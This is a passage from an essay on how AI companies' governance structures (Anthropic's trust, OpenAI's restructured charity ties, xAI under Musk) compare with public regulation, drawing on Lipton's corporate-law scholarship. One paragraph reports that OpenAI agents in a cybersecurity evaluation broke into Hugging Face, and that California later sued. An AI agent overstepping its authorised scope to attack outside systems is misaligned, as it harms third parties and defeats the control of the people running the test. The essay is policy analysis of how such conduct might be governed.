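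Gioino reports that Unilever's market value fell by between $20 billion and $26 billion in the months after the announcement. Much of that fall may have had other causes, such as investors' bad reaction in January 2022 to Unilever's failed bid for GSK's consumer health business. But the argument that the directors defeated their own purpose doesn't depend on the share price.

Fried and Reiter's other example of failure is OpenAI. In their account, the board fired Altman at least partly for the sake of safety, nearly destroyed the company, and ended up with Altman back in charge and many of the most safety-minded researchers gone. This is weaker evidence than Ben & Jerry's that giving people a mission is dangerous. The directors handled the firing badly, but if the WilmerHale review was right, they were removing an executive they didn't trust, as any board might. Fried and Reiter have only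 three companies to study, and they acknowledge that guardians might work well elsewhere.

Fried and Reiter thank Lipton for comments on the paper, though this does not mean she agrees with it, and Noah Feldman, who helped develop Anthropic's trust. Lipton has made a related objection to asset managers, arguing that they have no special right to decide how other people's savings should serve the public. One could raise the same objection to trustees who choose one another. But Fried and Reiter are mainly concerned with how guardians can harm investors, while Lipton writes more often about how companies harm everyone else.

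### Who can dismiss Anthropic's trustees?

Fried and Reiter regard Anthropic as safer for investors than OpenAI because, when they wrote in May 2026, a large enough majority of stockholders could dismiss the trustees. Fried and Reiter call this a "kill switch". Fried told Gioino that he expects the trustees to back down if investors strongly oppose them, so the trustees can push the company in a certain direction but "can't go too far". The stockholders' power to dismiss the trustees also makes them more likely to do too little.

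The lawyers who designed the trust had defended this arrangement well before Fried and Reiter's paper. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), they described the stockholders' power as a safeguard and the trust as a modest experiment. The majority needed to use that power would rise over time, because the lawyers thought the company would need a firmer commitment to its mission as its technology became more powerful. On Fried and Reiter's reasoning, a drawback is that the trustees would become hardest to remove just when their mistakes could do the most damage.

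Public investors probably cannot use the kill switch now. According to loops, the charter in force in October 2026 gave shareholders no way to override the trust without its consent, and any such power was presumably in the trust's own agreement, which was not public. That month Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which created a new class of shares giving employees a vote on a few specified matters. Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If stockholders as a whole also kept some power to dissolve the trust, and the general voting rules apply, the public could not reach even a simple majority without the founders.

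Fried and Reiter saw the switch as protection for investors, but insiders would now be most able to use it. Each founder held about 240 million ordinary shares, worth roughly $21 billion at the closing price on November 20, so the founders have reason to care about the share price. They have also pledged to give away 80% of their equity. The trustees may therefore have less to fear from an unhappy pension fund than from a disagreement with the founders they are supposed to oversee.

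### xAI and control by one founder

Fried and Reiter add that guardians at one or two companies achieve little if a competitor without guardians sells what those companies hold back. Musk's xAI is such a competitor. He set it up in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, that state's version of a PBC. According to state records that CNBC obtained in 2025, the company had dropped this status by May 9, 2024, while Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its mission.

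Lipton has described benefit corporations as companies that exist only because their shareholders want them to, and xAI gave up the status soon after adopting it. Anthropic's founders could not give it up with their votes alone, because Delaware law requires the board to approve a charter change before shareholders vote on it, and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board.

In March 2025 xAI took over X, formerly Twitter, and SpaceX later acquired xAI. According to *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* (2026), a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, SpaceX then sold shares to the public in an offering that concentrated power with Musk, while Anthropic divided control among seven founders. Lipton and Levin devoted a podcast episode to the SpaceX offering that May.

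Lipton's *Every Billionaire is a Policy Failure* (2024) deals with Musk's purchase of Twitter. Its title is a slogan of the American left that blames public policy for the existence of billionaires. Twitter's directors accepted a high price for their shareholders, as corporate law encouraged them to do, and Musk gained control of a forum for public debate that later became part of his AI company. Lipton's later writing on Tesla makes a similar point. Applied to SpaceX, it suggests that the public may have reason to object to Musk's control even if investors are content with it.

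Musk can block an xAI product, and managers can too for as long as he lets them. SpaceX's directors have the usual legal authority over him, but he holds so much power that they are unlikely to use it against his wishes. Minority shareholders may find it hard to sue. SpaceX moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in 2024, and since 2025 Texas has allowed listed companies to require that shareholders own up to 3% of the stock before suing on the company's behalf. At a company worth $1 trillion, that threshold could be as high as $30 billion in stock.

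People who live near xAI's data center in Memphis can object to its pollution without owning stock in the company. In June 2025 the NAACP, a civil rights group, gave notice that it intended to sue xAI under the federal Clean Air Act over the gas turbines that power the site.

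## Whether company structures can replace public regulation

Lawyers usually sort the rules for companies into two groups. Internal regulation covers how a company makes decisions and how its managers deal with investors. External regulation, such as pollution limits, covers what companies may do to everyone else. On this view, Anthropic's trust is internal, and a law against releasing dangerous models would be external. Lipton argues in *Beyond Internal and External* (2020) that there is no clear line between internal and external regulation, though the claim that private governance can't replace public regulation seems to need one.

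### The many ways to regulate a company

Legislators often write rules about investors and managers to benefit other people. Lipton therefore classifies regulators' tactics regardless of whether lawyers call them internal or external. She hopes to find tactics that regulators underuse and to show that the state shapes even supposedly private arrangements.

Lipton explains in *Of Chameleons and ESG* (2024) that states chartered the first American corporations one at a time, usually for public works such as bridges and canals. Legislators used the charter to limit what the company could do and sometimes what it could charge. Some companies had to dissolve after a fixed period, such as ten years. These limits were practically the only corporate regulation. Once companies did business across state lines, the chartering state had little interest in how they behaved elsewhere, and business regulation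 moved into separate fields such as antitrust and employment law.

Governments never stopped using company structure as a tool, though. The examples in Lipton's 2024 articles fall into about seven groups. Each could have a counterpart for AI, but those below are hypothetical, and Lipton proposes none of them.

| Tactic | Lipton's example | Possible AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Require or forbid conduct | Minimum wage laws | A ban on releasing models that fail a set test |
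| Limit size | Early caps on a company's capital | A cap on computing power for training |
| Keep companies apart | Antitrust law's ban on competitors sharing directors | A ban on one investor holding board seats at two AI developers |
| Slow decisions down | The old rule that every shareholder must approve a merger | A waiting period before each major release |
| Change who decides | Employees on German boards | Board seats for safety specialists |
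| Steer investors | The duty of private pension funds to seek financial returns | Permission for those funds to weigh AI's risks to the public |
| Require information | Companies' reports to investors | Publication of safety test results |

The rules that slow companies down are the least familiar. In her review of Bainbridge's book, Lipton explains that when mergers required unanimous shareholder consent, a company with many scattered shareholders could hardly ever get it, so companies stayed smaller and kept to their original business. She suspects that some people who now want to separate the jobs of chair and chief executive care more about hampering companies than improving their decisions.

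Lipton returned to the subject in a 2024 book chapter, *Corporate Purpose and the Blurred Boundaries of Internal and External*, where she treats shareholder primacy as one of the designs that a government might impose for everyone's benefit. A legislature that leaves the election of directors to shareholders has therefore made a regulatory choice, even if it believes it is staying out of business decisions.

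### Disclosure to people who own no shares

Much of what outsiders know about who controls Anthropic comes from the document it filed in 2026 to sell shares. While the company was private, securities law did not require it to publish anything comparable.

Lipton described this gap in *Not Everything Is About Investors* (2020). Many laws make companies report particular facts, but only the federal securities laws make them describe the business as a whole. Regulators, competitors, workers and local communities have long relied on these descriptions, although Congress intended them for investors. Congress and the Securities and Exchange Commission have since made it easier to raise money without publishing these descriptions, so a company can now grow very large while the public knows little about it.

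Listing the company's shares solves only part of the problem. *Mixed Company* (Lipton, 2018) explains that investors use disclosure to compare companies, supply cheaper capital to the promising ones and monitor managers. The reports therefore concentrate on financial information. Someone who wants to know about working conditions has to argue that they affect returns, which may distort the answer. Disclosure gives investors the information they need to press managers for profit, but doesn't give anyone else the information they would need to make harmful profits expensive.

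In *Corporate Reporting*, Lipton (2022) proposes that all large companies report to stakeholders, whether or not they have public investors. Assets, revenue and number of employees would determine which companies count as large. These companies would have to report on their finances (including taxes and compliance with antitrust law), governance, environmental impact, treatment of workers, political activity, and protection of customers (including safety and privacy). Regulators could then spot bad practices, workers could choose better employers, and customers could buy elsewhere.

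Reformers proposed general corporate disclosure in the Progressive Era and again in the 1970s, but both times lawmakers settled for disclosure to investors, expecting investors to represent society. Lipton thinks this compromise has failed. In 2022 her model was the European Union, which was building a reporting system for stakeholders as well as investors. The EU has since narrowed that system considerably, so disclosure rules are open to political attack too.

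Lipton's list would need additions for AI. A chatbot could help a thief empty the bank account of someone who may not be the developer's customer, so a heading on customer protection would not clearly cover that risk. Developers would also have to report serious incidents and any dangerous abilities they find in testing. Some of those details would help attackers, so they should go only to a regulator.

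California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. It applies to private companies as well as listed ones. But the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which would not deter a company with billions of dollars in revenue. Even perfect disclosure helps people only if they can act on it. Customers can cancel their subscriptions and engineers can resign, but members of the public with no ties to the company have to rely on a regulator or a court.

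### From weak tools to public rules

Lipton has not set out a full argument that AI needs public rules. Her work supplies the first three steps of one, and the rest is inference:

1. Shareholders alone elect the directors of an ordinary company, and courts rarely question the directors' business decisions. People without shares therefore have little hold over the board. (Lipton)
2. Running a company for its shareholders serves the public only if laws and markets make harmful conduct unprofitable. (Lipton)
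3. Companies can often prevent this by lobbying against new laws, moving to places with weaker ones, or dragging out lawsuits until the penalty is smaller than the harm. (Lipton, setting out the stakeholder theorists' case)
4. At OpenAI and Anthropic, people other than ordinary investors choose most or all of the directors. But the public can't replace those people or sue to enforce the mission. (Inference from the companies' structures)
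5. An AI accident could injure people who never dealt with the developer and cost more than it could pay. Because shareholders aren't liable for a company's debts, the victims would bear the rest. (Inference; Lipton explains limited liability but doesn't apply it to AI)
6. Some public body therefore needs the power to set minimum safety rules for every developer, including any that has no mission. (Inference)

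Step 3 counts against step 6. If companies can weaken or outlast regulators, they can do the same to an AI regulator. Lipton's own example is the National Labor Relations Board. It found that Amazon and Starbucks had repeatedly broken the law in fighting unions, but it had no power to fine them, so breaking the law was worthwhile for the companies. The argument shows that the structures AI companies have chosen are not enough, but not that any particular regulator would do better. A regulator without the power to stop a release or impose a painful fine probably wouldn't.

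Private governance might also prevent regulation altogether. In the same article, which grew out of a September 2023 lecture, Lipton notes that several technology companies had recently signed a voluntary pledge on the ethical development of AI. She allows that they may have felt a moral responsibility, but finds it more plausible that they wanted to persuade Congress that it need not regulate much. Companies can also easily drop practices they adopted mainly for show when the politics change. Lipton observes that companies appointed Black directors rapidly after the George Floyd protests of 2020 and then slowed down just as rapidly.

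Defenders of shareholder primacy have similarly argued against reformers that changes inside companies could get in the way of more effective laws. Kovvali (2023), in *Stark Choices for Corporate Reform*, points out that this claim had become influential without proper analysis. Lipton's remark is about what companies probably wanted from the pledge, not evidence that they got it. California passed SB 53 two years later.

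### When the state writes the governance rules

If governments can regulate a company by changing who runs it, then a structure inside a company can be a form of public regulation. The conclusion about AI therefore has to be narrower: a structure that a company chooses for itself, and can abandon on its own, can't replace rules that the public can enforce. A board could abolish a voluntary safety committee at its next meeting, but not an identical committee required by law.

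OpenAI's committee is closer to the second kind. OpenAI began as a Delaware charity with its main operations in California, so the attorneys general of both states had authority over its charitable assets. They used it to set conditions on the restructuring of October 2025. The OpenAI Foundation's safety committee can halt the release of a model even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. On safety and security, the directors of the business must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. An ordinary PBC has no such rule. Public officials thus used charity law to regulate the company's internal governance by changing its directors' duties.

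This is the best evidence that the blurred boundary matters, but it would be hard to repeat. The attorneys general had leverage because OpenAI had been a charity and wanted to restructure, whereas Anthropic and xAI were never charities. The conditions also let the committee decide when a model is too dangerous. If the committee approved a model that later caused a disaster, an attorney general would struggle to prove a breach of the agreement.

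Private enforcement has gone worse. Elon Musk, who helped found and fund OpenAI, sued over its alleged abandonment of its mission and lost before a jury in May 2026. The verdict doesn't establish that OpenAI has been faithful to its mission. But Musk lost even though he could afford years of litigation and had known the founders from the beginning, advantages that few people who worry about OpenAI's conduct have. He also owned a competitor, which left him poorly placed to represent the public.

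California's second intervention was a lawsuit that did not depend on OpenAI's structure. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state sued in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times reported. California could bring the same kind of claim against a developer with no charitable past and no safety committee. The power to halt a release, part of the 2025 conditions, would not by itself have prevented the damage, because the agents did it during a test. But the lawsuit came four months after the break-in, and California still has to prove its case.

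The old distinction still matters in one practical way, because it affects which rules a state can impose. Under the internal affairs doctrine, the law of the state where a company is incorporated controls its governance, and Lipton describes how courts have turned this from a general preference into a strict requirement. If California ordered every AI developer to reorganize its board, a company incorporated in Texas could object that Texas law governs its board. It would have a much weaker objection to a California rule about how it tests models in California. External rules are therefore legally safer for a state that wants to regulate AI companies incorporated elsewhere, while Congress could use either kind.

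### The case for private governance

The people inside an AI company see its test results first. If a model unexpectedly helps a tester design a weapon, the company can cancel the release the same day. A regulator would have to learn of the result, understand it and have legal authority to act, perhaps under a statute written before anyone imagined the problem. Lipton acknowledges that companies often have more expertise than their regulators, but she treats this as a reason to worry about corporate power.

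Mission-aligned structures, which Weiss has analyzed, try to give that knowledge to people who have less to gain from ignoring it. At their best, they also let a trustee object to a product that is still legal because it would hurt people. But speed and knowledge help only if the people who have them are willing to lose money. People who can stop a release in an afternoon can approve one just as quickly, and the public may not find out what the tests showed.

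Fan and Nguyen would address part of this problem by requiring boards to have a safety committee. The committee would have inside information, and a company would need one even if it was founded without a mission, so the requirement would apply to xAI as much as to OpenAI. Lipton's criticism of Delaware's 2025 amendments suggests that the committee's effectiveness would depend heavily on who chose its members. If Musk could choose and remove the members of xAI's committee, it would do little to constrain him. A stronger law would protect members from dismissal and require them to tell a regulator when managers overruled them.

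Gadinis, the Berkeley law professor, favors independent evaluation. It would give outsiders some of the technical knowledge that only the company now has and let them compare developers. It would also give some evidence of how well a PBC's directors balance profit and safety. Evaluators can't judge the whole balance, but they can find out whether a model helps people make weapons or evades its safeguards. But if the company hires the evaluators, it may look for lenient ones, and if it limits what they see or publish, the public will get a reassuring report on the wrong questions. An evaluation also can't stop anything unless someone is required to act on a bad result.

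Lévesque concluded in November 2026 that company structure alone does not hold companies to their missions. The OpenAI board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman in 2023 supports this. The objection does not defeat the proposals of Fan and Nguyen and of Gadinis if a law gives a public authority a role in them. For example, a law could require a developer to give its safety committee an outside evaluation before each major release and to send a copy to a regulator that could order a delay. The company would still do most of the work and make most of the decisions, but its directors would no longer be the only people able to hold back a release.
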